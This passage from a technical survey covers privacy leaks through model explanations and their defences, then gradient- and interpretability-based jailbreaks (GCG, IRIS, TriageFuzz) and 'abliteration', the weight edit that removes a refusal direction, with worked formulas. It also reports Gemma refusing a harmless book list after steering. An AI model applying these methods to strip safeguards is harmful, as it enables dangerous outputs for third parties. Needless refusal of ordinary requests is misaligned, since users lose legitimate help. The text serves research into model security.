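SmoothGrad and LIME, which query the model on many altered versions of the input, leaked nothing in these tests. Shokri and colleagues suspected that this was due to a flaw in the explanations. The altered inputs are often unrealistic, so the scores may poorly reflect how the model treats real records, including those it memorised. The evidence for LIME is also limited. Because LIME is slow to compute, they ran smaller experiments with models trained on only 1,000 records each, and the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data in that setting.

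Later attacks were more effective because they used the explanation differently. Oksuz and colleagues describe one, by Liu and co-authors, that alters the parts of an image the explanation marks as important and measures how fast the model's confidence changes. It worked with all seven explanation methods tested, including SmoothGrad and LIME. If the attacker accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, the attack identifies 2.2–3.7% of the members of the training data. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, that would mean 220 to 370 correct identifications and 10 mistakes. But a version that used no explanations also did much better than older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

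Counterfactual explanations can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, because training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary. In one credit dataset, the distance from a record to its counterfactual identified about 5% of training records at a false alarm rate of 1%, but in several other tests it was close to useless.

### Explanations that show training records

Example-based explanations reveal training data by design, because they show users the training records that most influenced a decision. A training record usually strongly influences the model's decision about that same record, so an attacker who submits someone's record will often get it back if it was in the training data. An attacker who does get it back knows for certain that the model was trained on it.

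Shokri and colleagues measured how often this happens, using simple models trained on about 2,000 records each.

| Training data | Revealed if the service shows 1 record | 5 records | 10 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Diabetes patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

Unusual records were often more exposed. With one record shown, the service revealed the records of 61% of patients under 10, who made up 0.2% of the hospital data, compared with 33% of all patients. However, Black people in the census data were slightly less exposed than average. The greater exposure of unusual records is a concern because regulators want explanations partly to protect minorities from biased decisions.

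An attacker who starts with no records can also try to recover them. Shokri and colleagues designed a search that avoids regions where known records dominate the explanations. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, each as the 2,048 numbers the model took as input. On the census and hospital data, which have far fewer features, the same search found less than 5% of the records.

A leaked explanation can also expose the data of the person who received it, even if the model never trained on that data. For a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If income has a weight of 0.5, the average income is 30 and the report gives income a Shapley value of 5, the person's income must be 40. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof that this method recovers exact values for linear models, and attacks that recover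 approximate values from commercial services.

### Defences and their cost

The most thorough defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. This guarantee also covers any explanation computed from the finished model alone. Differential privacy does not stop copying or protect people who use the model later. In tests by Liu and co-authors, it weakened their attack but substantially reduced the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations.

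Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, looked for something cheaper. They left the model alone and changed the explanations, either by adjusting the settings of the explanation method or by editing the scores in three steps. An explanation of (4, 0.6, 0.05) shows how the editing works:

1. Clipping limits extreme scores. With a limit of 1, the scores become (1, 0.6, 0.05).
2. Masking sets weak scores to zero, which gives (1, 0.6, 0).
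3. Random noise changes each score a little, perhaps to (1.03, 0.55, −0.02).

The tests covered 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and used an attack that relies only on the explanation. The defences reduced the share of training-set members the attack identified by 46.5% to 95%. The reported average loss in the explanations' usefulness was at most 3.3%.

That figure measures only stability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable but would tell the user nothing. In the example above, the first feature went from almost seven times as important as the second to less than twice as important. Ben Hmida and colleagues considered a measure of how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour, but rejected it because its values were inconsistent between methods. It is therefore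 still unknown how much these defences reduce the accuracy of explanations.

The attack is a worst case because it was trained on some of the target's real training records, which an outsider would rarely have. The defences have no mathematical guarantee, so a better attack might defeat them.

Protecting only the model's predictions doesn't stop attackers from identifying its training data. MemGuard, one defence, adds noise to the probabilities a service returns but leaves the heat maps unchanged. With access to the heat maps, the attack by Liu and co-authors still distinguished members of the training set from non-members well.

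### Displayed reasoning and refusals

Reasoning models, which became common after late 2024, are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a service displays this text, users can treat it as an explanation, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The text often includes the model's reasoning about whether to refuse the request.

*H-CoT* (Kuo et al., 2025) showed that attackers can exploit the reasoning a model displays by altering it and feeding it back to the model along with a dangerous request. Kuo and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on a benchmark called Malicious-Educator, which disguises extremely dangerous requests as teaching material. It contains 50 requests in ten categories, according to Cyber Security News' *Research Jailbreaked OpenAI o1/o3, DeepSeek-R1, & Gemini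 2.0 Flash Thinking Models*. Without the attack, o1 refused about 98% of them. The attack lowered the refusal rate to below 2%, according to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey.

The fall in refusals is too large to be due to chance, although the benchmark is small, newer models have replaced all of those tested, and the refusal rate does not measure how useful the answers were.

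OpenAI was already hiding o1's raw reasoning when Kuo and colleagues attacked the model. When it announced o1 in September 2024, the company said it wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. This required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI would not train the reasoning to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, but not protection against jailbreaks. A rival can train its own model on displayed reasoning, which is another way to copy a model from its explanations.

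OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the model's reasoning had disadvantages, and offered users a model-written summary instead. The software developer Simon Willison objected that people who build on these models need to see how a model interpreted their prompt, and that hiding this was a step backwards. OpenAI also charges users for the hidden reasoning tokens as output. A summary helps with neither problem if it omits the step where the model went wrong.

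Some other laboratories showed users their models' full reasoning at first and later switched to summaries. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while warning that attackers might use it to design better jailbreaks. It switched to summaries for most long reasoning with Claude 4 in May 2025, and Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries the same month. The Chinese company DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning in full and also released the model's weights, so anyone who runs R1 themselves can read all of its output.

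Hiding a model's raw reasoning may provide limited protection. Kuo and colleagues succeeded against o1 even though its users saw only summaries. Some attacks don't need the displayed text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with long stretches of harmless reasoning and reported success rates of 94% to 100% on four models from 2025. Hiding the raw text probably does more to prevent copying than jailbreaks, because an imitator needs large amounts of it, while a jailbreak may need only a few examples.

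### The legal duty to explain

A laboratory can decide whether to display a chatbot's reasoning, but a company that makes automated decisions about people in the European Union has less choice about what it discloses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's highest court ruled on what this means in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to explain the logic behind the assessment or give sufficient reasons for withholding it. The Austrian courts then asked the EU court exactly what the company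 had to disclose.

The Court of Justice of the European Union states in its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The law firm CMS uses "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" as the subtitle of its *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025).

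The court also suggested that a suitable explanation might describe how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind Aïvodji and colleagues used to copy models, so providing it could still expose companies' secrets.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority rather than simply refuse, according to a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The court or authority then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation, case by case.

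The conflict may be smaller in practice than in the experiments. The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of decisions about themselves, but it does not oblige a company to answer hundreds of invented applications. Checking identities would block most of the attacks above. Customers could still pool their explanations. In the experiments, counterfactuals for 250 realistic records were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original about 90% of the time or more.

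Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring of individuals, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

It is less clear when this right took effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of its rules. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed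 part, so a company could argue that the right has no effect until that rule applies. The GDPR right does not depend on the Act's dates, so someone refused credit by an algorithm can already demand an explanation.

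## Gradients and internal representations used to write jailbreak prompts

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute explanations without asking a company for them. With images, the gradient leads almost directly to an attack, because the attacker can make each pixel slightly brighter or darker. Text can't be changed in such small steps, since a prompt can contain "cat" or "dog" but nothing 1% of the way between them. An attacker who simply follows the gradient therefore ends up with something that is not text.

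### From single letters to universal triggers

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, got around this by using the gradient only to rank possible replacements. They attacked a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time. At every position, its input has one number for each symbol in the alphabet: 1 for the symbol that is there and 0 for all the others. The gradient therefore also covers symbols that are not in the text. If J is again the training cost, the estimated effect of replacing symbol a with symbol b is

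change in J ≈ ∂J/∂b − ∂J/∂a

Suppose the gradient is 0.2 for the current letter and 1.7, 1.2 and −0.4 for three possible replacements. The estimated changes are 1.5, 1.0 and −0.6, so the first replacement looks best. A 200-character story in a 70-symbol alphabet allows 13,800 single replacements. Testing each would take a separate run of the model, but one run and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate the effects of them all.

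The attack fooled an ordinary classifier on 98% of the stories, and in a related test it changed about 4% of the characters on average. People could still sort the altered stories by topic almost as well as the originals. As with images, the gradient also helped the defence. Training on stories altered using the gradient cut the attack's success rate to 69%, compared with 96% after training on randomly altered stories.

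Whole words were harder to replace, because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only words with similar meanings, they found attacks for 2% of reviews.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided this problem by adding words to the original text without changing it. They averaged the gradient over many inputs to find a "trigger", a short sequence of words that would work on almost any input. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a word is a large change, so the top-ranked replacement may not be the best one. In the example above, running the model might show that the first replacement changes the loss by only 0.3 and the second by 0.9. Their search therefore ran the model on the most promising candidates and kept the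 ones that worked best.

Three unrelated words placed before positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a single added word reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where it did follow, including for a model that Wallace and colleagues had not used to find the word. A trigger that made the small language model GPT-2 produce racist text also worked on a version three times as large.

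Wallace and colleagues presented triggers as a way to analyse models as well as attack them. Because a trigger works on nearly any input, it reveals a general pattern in the model's behaviour. The single-word triggers confirmed that models were relying on shortcuts in their training data instead of comparing the two sentences.

### GCG: searching for a suffix that produces agreement

Attackers later used this kind of search against chatbots that refuse requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the greedy coordinate gradient attack, or GCG, which adds a suffix, usually gibberish, to a harmful request.

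GCG does not search for a suffix that produces a complete harmful answer, because there are many possible answers and the attacker may not know any of them. It aims for an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. A language model tends to continue in the manner in which it has begun, so an agreeable opening often leads to the rest of the answer. The search repeats three steps:

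1. It computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answer starts with the chosen opening. If the opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6.
2. It uses the gradient to rank replacement tokens at every position in the suffix.
3. It runs the model on a random sample of the highest-ranked replacements and keeps the one with the lowest loss. If the three probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the loss falls to 2.1.

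An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same but chose one position in advance at each step instead of comparing replacements across all positions. Zou and colleagues used each method to optimise a single suffix on 25 harmful requests, then added it to 100 new ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, complied with 84 of the new requests when the suffix came from comparing all positions, and 35 when it came from AutoPrompt. Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model that was easier to attack, complied with 98 under either method.

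They also optimised suffixes on several open-weight models at once and tested those suffixes on closed models. They shared early results with the main developers before publication. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | No attack | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
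| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The best-known figures come from the last column, where the attacker gets several tries. The results for Google's PaLM-2 are even more generous to the attacker, because they count an attack as successful if any of eight responses to a prompt was harmful. But even the results for single suffixes showed that an attacker could prepare a jailbreak on a model they ran themselves and use it on a commercial one.

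Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. This fits with what Angell and colleagues later found, that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models. Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse, because the suffix became too specialised to the models used in the search.

GCG's transfer between models has since looked less reliable. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes jailbreak transfer as still limited. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that on Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model, suffixes optimised with the model's own gradients succeeded 53.65% of the time, compared with 25.90% for suffixes from other models.

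### Why a meaningless suffix can stop a refusal

GCG requires gradients but not a theory of how the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues later looked for such a theory using the refusal direction, which they had ablated to stop chat models from refusing.

Researchers found a suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They then ran the model on 128 harmful requests in three forms: alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. For the plain requests, the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to form its answer, had a large component along the refusal direction. Random suffixes changed this component little, while the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen for harmless requests.

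The signal reaches that last token through attention, which consists of many parallel units called heads. Each head gives some tokens more weight than others. Arditi and colleagues picked out the eight heads that added most to the refusal direction. These heads normally gave most weight to the harmful request, but with the adversarial suffix, they gave most of it to the suffix.

Suppose the request carries a refusal signal of 5 and the suffix carries none. A head that gives 80% of its weight to the request passes on a signal of 4. If the suffix takes 90% of the weight, leaving 10% for the request, the head passes on only 0.5. The harmful words are still in the prompt, but little of the information that would lead to a refusal reaches the point where the answer begins.

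Arditi and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because it covers one suffix on one model. *JailbreakScope*, a wider study by He, Wang and colleagues, complicates it. Across seven kinds of jailbreak and five models, they measured the activity of the head that contributed most to refusal words and the head that contributed most to words of agreement. On Llama-2-7B, GCG left the refusal head as active as it was for plain harmful requests but raised the agreement head's activity almost to the level usual for harmless requests. In the other four models, the refusal head kept between 73% and 99% of its normal activity.

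On those models, GCG seems to have worked largely by strengthening agreement until it outweighed refusal. Both studies may be right, because they used different models, and He and colleagues reported one refusal head per model, while Arditi and colleagues measured eight heads and the overall signal. PAIR, a method that uses only the target's answers, produced nearly the same pattern as GCG in the two heads on Llama-2-7B, so an attacker can evidently produce these internal effects without knowing about them.

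A third study found no sign that suppressing safety features explains which jailbreaks succeed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) traced how features influence one another inside Llama-2-7B. Success correlated with changes in the paths between features (0.46), and switching off the three most suspicious features did not stop any of the successful attacks. However, only four of the 30 main test prompts succeeded, and the prompts used tricks such as role-play rather than optimised suffixes.

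### Aiming at the refusal mechanism

A model that begins its answer agreeably may still refuse a harmful request. In *Subspace Rerouting*, a blog post about his own attack method, Thomas Winninger describes running GCG on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for about an hour and a half. The search succeeded in making the model begin with the chosen opening, but the model then refused.

In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) collected activations for pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes were over 95% accurate by the third layer. The attack searches for a suffix much as GCG does, but its loss instead measures how far the activations are from the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

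This turns the jailbreak into the older problem of pushing an input across a classifier's boundary. Each step also takes less computation, because the search can stop running the model at the layer where the probe sits. One search on Llama 3.2 1B took 16 seconds. That time can't be compared directly with the failed GCG run, which used a different and larger model, but Winninger and colleagues report success rates of 80–95% within minutes or seconds on four models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

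They also tried to draw the attention of specific heads away from the harmful words, as Arditi and colleagues had seen successful suffixes do. This produced weaker jailbreaks, but it tested whether knowing the internals mattered. On Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, it worked only when the search targeted heads that interpretability methods had linked to refusal. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, targeting almost any head in the later layers worked, which suggests that the model's refusals were too fragile for the choice of heads to matter.

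Another version searched for suffixes that reproduce the effect of steering. Steering normally requires an attacker to change the activations directly while the model runs, but adding the suffix to the prompt changed them in a similar way. An attacker could therefore develop the suffix with full access to a model and then use it where the same model accepts only text.

None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters, and Winninger warns that the method may not work on larger ones. Crossing the probe's boundary did not guarantee a harmful answer. The training examples were mostly about hacking, and some suffixes led the model to answer questions about bombs with harmless computer code that used "Bomb" as a name.

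### Adding a penalty for refusal

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, kept GCG's original goal and added a second one. Their method, IRIS, penalises a suffix for leaving activations that point along the refusal direction:

loss = (1 − β) × (loss for the opening) + β × (sum of the squared refusal signals)

IRIS measures the refusal signals at the prompt's last token in each layer and uses β to balance the two goals. Suppose suffix A has an opening loss of 2 and refusal signals of 3 and 1 at two layers, while suffix B has an opening loss of 3 and signals of 1 and 1. GCG would select A because its opening loss is lower. With β at 0.5, A scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (3² + 1²) = 6 and B scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (1² + 1²) = 2.5, so IRIS selects B, which has the lower score.

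IRIS also replaces the stock phrase used as the target opening. It ablates the refusal direction, records how the model answers, and uses that answer as the target, so the target is something the model would plausibly write.

On Llama-3, GCG succeeded on 2% of 50 harmful requests and IRIS on 58%. Most of the difference comes from the penalty, since IRIS still succeeded on about 50% with the stock phrase. This is stronger evidence for the value of interpretability than a comparison between unrelated attacks, because both attacks used the same search method on the same model.

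GCG's weakness was partly bad luck, though. Huang and colleagues noticed that a few of its suffixes worked much better than the rest, often on requests other than the one they were optimized for. Choosing the best of 50 suffixes raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 18% on Llama-3 and from 34% to 88% on Llama-2, without using the refusal direction. The researchers suspected that these suffixes happened to disable refusal in general, which gave them the idea for IRIS.

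To test whether the penalty also improves transfer, they then developed suffixes on Llama-3, chose the best one for each method, and added it to 50 new requests. AutoDAN, the second method in the table, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the more successful ones.

| Target model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
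| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |

The penalty helped in every case, even though it used the internals of a different company's model. The same approach reached 48% on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. All of the targeted models are now old. The test used 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points and the smaller gains are uncertain. Success rates were somewhat lower on a second set of requests, for example 73% instead of 86% on GPT-4o mini.

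### Finding the words that trigger a refusal

A closed service can limit how many queries a customer sends and suspend accounts that keep trying to jailbreak it. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageFuzz, a method that uses interpretability to jailbreak models with fewer queries. It analyzes an open-weight model to select which parts of a prompt to rewrite before sending it to the target.

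The approach depends on different models reacting to similar things. Chen and colleagues trained a refusal probe on each of several models and compared how the probes ranked the same prompts. The rankings were very similar, with correlations often close to 0.9 when the probes read a middle layer.

TriageFuzz first finds the attention head whose removal most disturbs the open-weight model's representation of harmful requests. It uses the weight this head gives each token as an attribution score, and a second language model rewrites only the highest-scoring phrases. If the target still refuses, TriageFuzz uses the probe to estimate which failed versions came closest to succeeding and concentrates its search on those.

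Chen and colleagues compared TriageFuzz with PAIR and TAP, two leading methods that need only the target's answers. In PAIR, an attacking model reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt. TAP explores several rewrites at once and drops the weaker ones. With 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz succeeded on 88–96% of requests across six open-weight models, while the best competing method on each model succeeded on 48.5–81.5%. On Gemma-7B, TriageFuzz needed 18 queries to reach a 90% success rate, compared with 62 for the best competing method. It also succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o with 25 queries.

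When Chen and colleagues turned off the token scores and rewrote random parts of the prompt instead, success rates rose more slowly, so the scores were part of the reason the attack worked faster. A single automatic classifier judged success, so the absolute rates may be too high, but that should matter less when comparing methods.

GCG succeeded on at most 3% of requests in the same test, but this is a poor measure of its strength because Chen and colleagues counted every run of the target model as a query, and GCG needs many runs. An attacker who has the weights can run the model as often as they like.

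### How much of an advantage do the internals give?

Gradients alone used to give a clear advantage. In results that Arditi and colleagues cite, GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded on 34.5% of requests to Llama-2 7B and 83.5% to Qwen 14B, while PAIR, which doesn't, succeeded on 7.5% and 51.5%. On Llama-3, gradient-free attacks may now do better. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests in Huang and colleagues' test, while TAP, which doesn't use gradients, reached 48.5% within 25 queries in Chen and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests and graders, but it suggests that an attacker now gains more from knowing what to target than from having gradients.

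An attacker who has a model's weights may not need a jailbreak prompt, because they can edit the model instead. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) removed several refusal directions from each of eight open-weight models, and these edits succeeded more often than GCG on all eight. The method also used the same directions for every request, while GCG had to search for a new suffix each time. Prompts based on internals are therefore most useful against models that the attacker cannot edit.

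The newest closed models remain vulnerable to attackers who see only text. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. He counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
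| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Most of the attacks that still worked against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were adaptive, meaning that the attacking model revised its prompt after seeing the target's response. Successful attacks usually needed only one or two rounds. Fable 5.1 was also vulnerable to a single persuasive rewrite, although Franco used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain some of the difference. Fable 5 did better under TAP partly because it returned no response to 44% of the prompts in the TAP and persuasion tests. Among TAP prompts that got a response, the attack success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5.

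These results show that an attacker can still break leading models without knowing their internals. They do not show whether such knowledge would help, because Franco did not test GCG, IRIS or TriageFuzz. The poor results for fixed disguises are also weak evidence about optimised suffixes, which work differently. The closest evidence is that TriageFuzz reduced the number of queries needed on GPT-4o and smaller models, but this may not hold for models released two years later.

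Even Franco's attacks depended partly on interpretability. Most chatbots would refuse to write thousands of jailbreak prompts, so he used open-weight models from which someone had already removed the refusal direction. A model retrained to stop refusing might also have worked, but the edited ones were free to download.

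## The refusal direction: finding it and removing it

The edited models that Franco used to write jailbreaks came out of an attempt to explain refusals. In the winter of 2023–24, a group of researchers looked for the "refusal circuit" of a chat model, the attention heads and neurons that work together to produce a refusal. In their first report, the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), they reported finding a rough outline of one but gaining little insight from it. They then tried the simpler idea that many different harmful requests all produce the same signal partway through the network, and that the model refuses whenever that signal is present.

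If the refusal direction controls refusal, removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Researchers already knew that adding a direction could cause refusals. In 2023, one team added a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B and raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Removing refusals had proved harder. Another team steered a model's multiple-choice answers away from refusal, but the same steering did not stop the model from refusing in open-ended responses.

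### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They needed only the model's activations at the end of the prompt, not its answers. In a chat model's prompt, the software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer.

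For each layer and each of these token positions, they averaged the activations over the harmful instructions, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of (4, 5) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). The difference is r = (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by the length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points the same way.

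This produces a candidate for every combination of layer and position, most of which are not very useful. To choose one, the researchers used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Removing a good candidate had to reduce refusals of the harmful instructions, and adding it had to cause refusals of the harmless ones. Removing it also had to leave the model's output on harmless instructions almost unchanged. Without this last condition, the search might have picked a direction that stops refusals by breaking the model.

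### Adding it, ablating it and editing the weights

To add the direction, the researchers changed the activations x at the layer where they had found it:

x′ = x + r

In the toy example, this moves the average harmless activation from (1, 1) to (4, 5), exactly where the average harmful activation was.

To ablate the direction, they subtracted whatever part of x lay along it:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The number r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along r̂. For r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Multiplying r̂ by 2 gives (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting that from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The researchers removed this component at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could add it back.

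Ablation turns both toy means into (0.16, −0.12) because they differed only along r. Individual requests can still differ in other ways, which is one reason an edited model can still distinguish a question about bombs from one about bread.

An attacker does not have to intervene every time the model runs. Each component writes to the residual stream by multiplying its own internal values by a matrix of weights, W. The same subtraction can be applied to the matrix once:

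W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Suppose W has the columns (2, 1) and (0, 5). Removing the part of each column along r̂ gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−2.4, 1.8). If the component's internal values are (1, 1), the original matrix writes (2, 6) to the stream and the edited one writes (−1.6, 1.2). Ablating (2, 6) directly also gives (−1.6, 1.2). The stream is a sum of such contributions, so if none of them has a part along r̂, the sum has none either. Editing every matrix that writes to the stream is therefore mathematically equivalent to ablating the activations.

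This permanent edit later became known as abliteration. The edited model is the same size as the original, runs at the same speed and works in ordinary software, so anyone with a copy can use it without knowing anything about activations.

### What happened to the refusals

Both predictions held in all 13 models. Ablating the direction largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests that had not been used to find it. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests and give reasons for refusing. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list five books on machine learning because such a list would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

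The researchers then compared the weight edit with published jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. After the edit, Qwen 14B complied with 84.3% of them under its default system prompt and 74.8% without it. Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% under its default system prompt, but 79.9% without it.

Arditi and colleagues attribute the Llama-2 gap to the model's system prompt, which contains explicit instructions to avoid harmful content. The edit removed the refusals that the model learned in training, but the edited model can still follow instructions, including instructions to refuse. Qwen's default system prompt contains no such rules.

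The 79.9% success rate without the system prompt is more relevant to an attacker, because anyone who has the weights can delete the prompt. With the prompt in place, the edit did worse on Llama-2 7B than GCG, which succeeded on 34.5% of requests. On Qwen 14B, the two methods did almost equally well.

The gap may be specific to Llama 2. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse them.

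### What the edit damages

Removing refusals is of little use to an attacker if the edit also ruins the model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on general benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the largest model in each of the five families, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points, and GSM8K scores by between −0.7 and +1.5.

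The exception was TruthfulQA, where the same five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. This benchmark asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Some of the questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that chat models learn to refuse. The edited models may therefore have become more willing to repeat false claims without necessarily losing any knowledge.

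The loss can be larger in other models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues ablated the difference-in-means direction in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. This lowered the models' TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. When the researchers instead ablated a direction found by a different method, the loss was 40% smaller on average. At least part of the loss must therefore come from estimating the direction imprecisely rather than from removing refusal.

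The toy example suggests how this can happen. The average harmless activation, (1, 1), already has a component of 1.4 along r̂. Ablation sets this component to zero, so it also changes how the model processes requests it would never have refused. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several later methods that try to preserve this component. It also cites a study in which the edit made models more optimistic in a decision task that had not triggered any refusals, a side effect that an ordinary knowledge test would miss.

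### One direction or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* shows that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals. The experiments do not rule out other directions that would also work, so the title suggests a stronger claim than they support.

A made-up example shows why these claims differ. Suppose a model refuses whenever two of its activation values add up to more than 5, and a harmful request produces (3, 3). Ablating either value leaves a sum of 3, so the model complies. Ablating a mixture of the two, such as (0.6, 0.8), leaves (0.48, −0.36), which adds up to 0.12. Ablating any direction between the two axes stops the refusal, even though the model uses both values.

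Wollschläger and colleagues looked for such regions in real models. They started with a random vector and adjusted it using gradients, rather than averaging activations, until it met three goals: ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it had to leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then searched for sets of perpendicular directions, requiring every mixture of them with non-negative weights to meet the same goals. They call such a region a concept cone; the one in the toy example has two dimensions. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly as its dimension increased.

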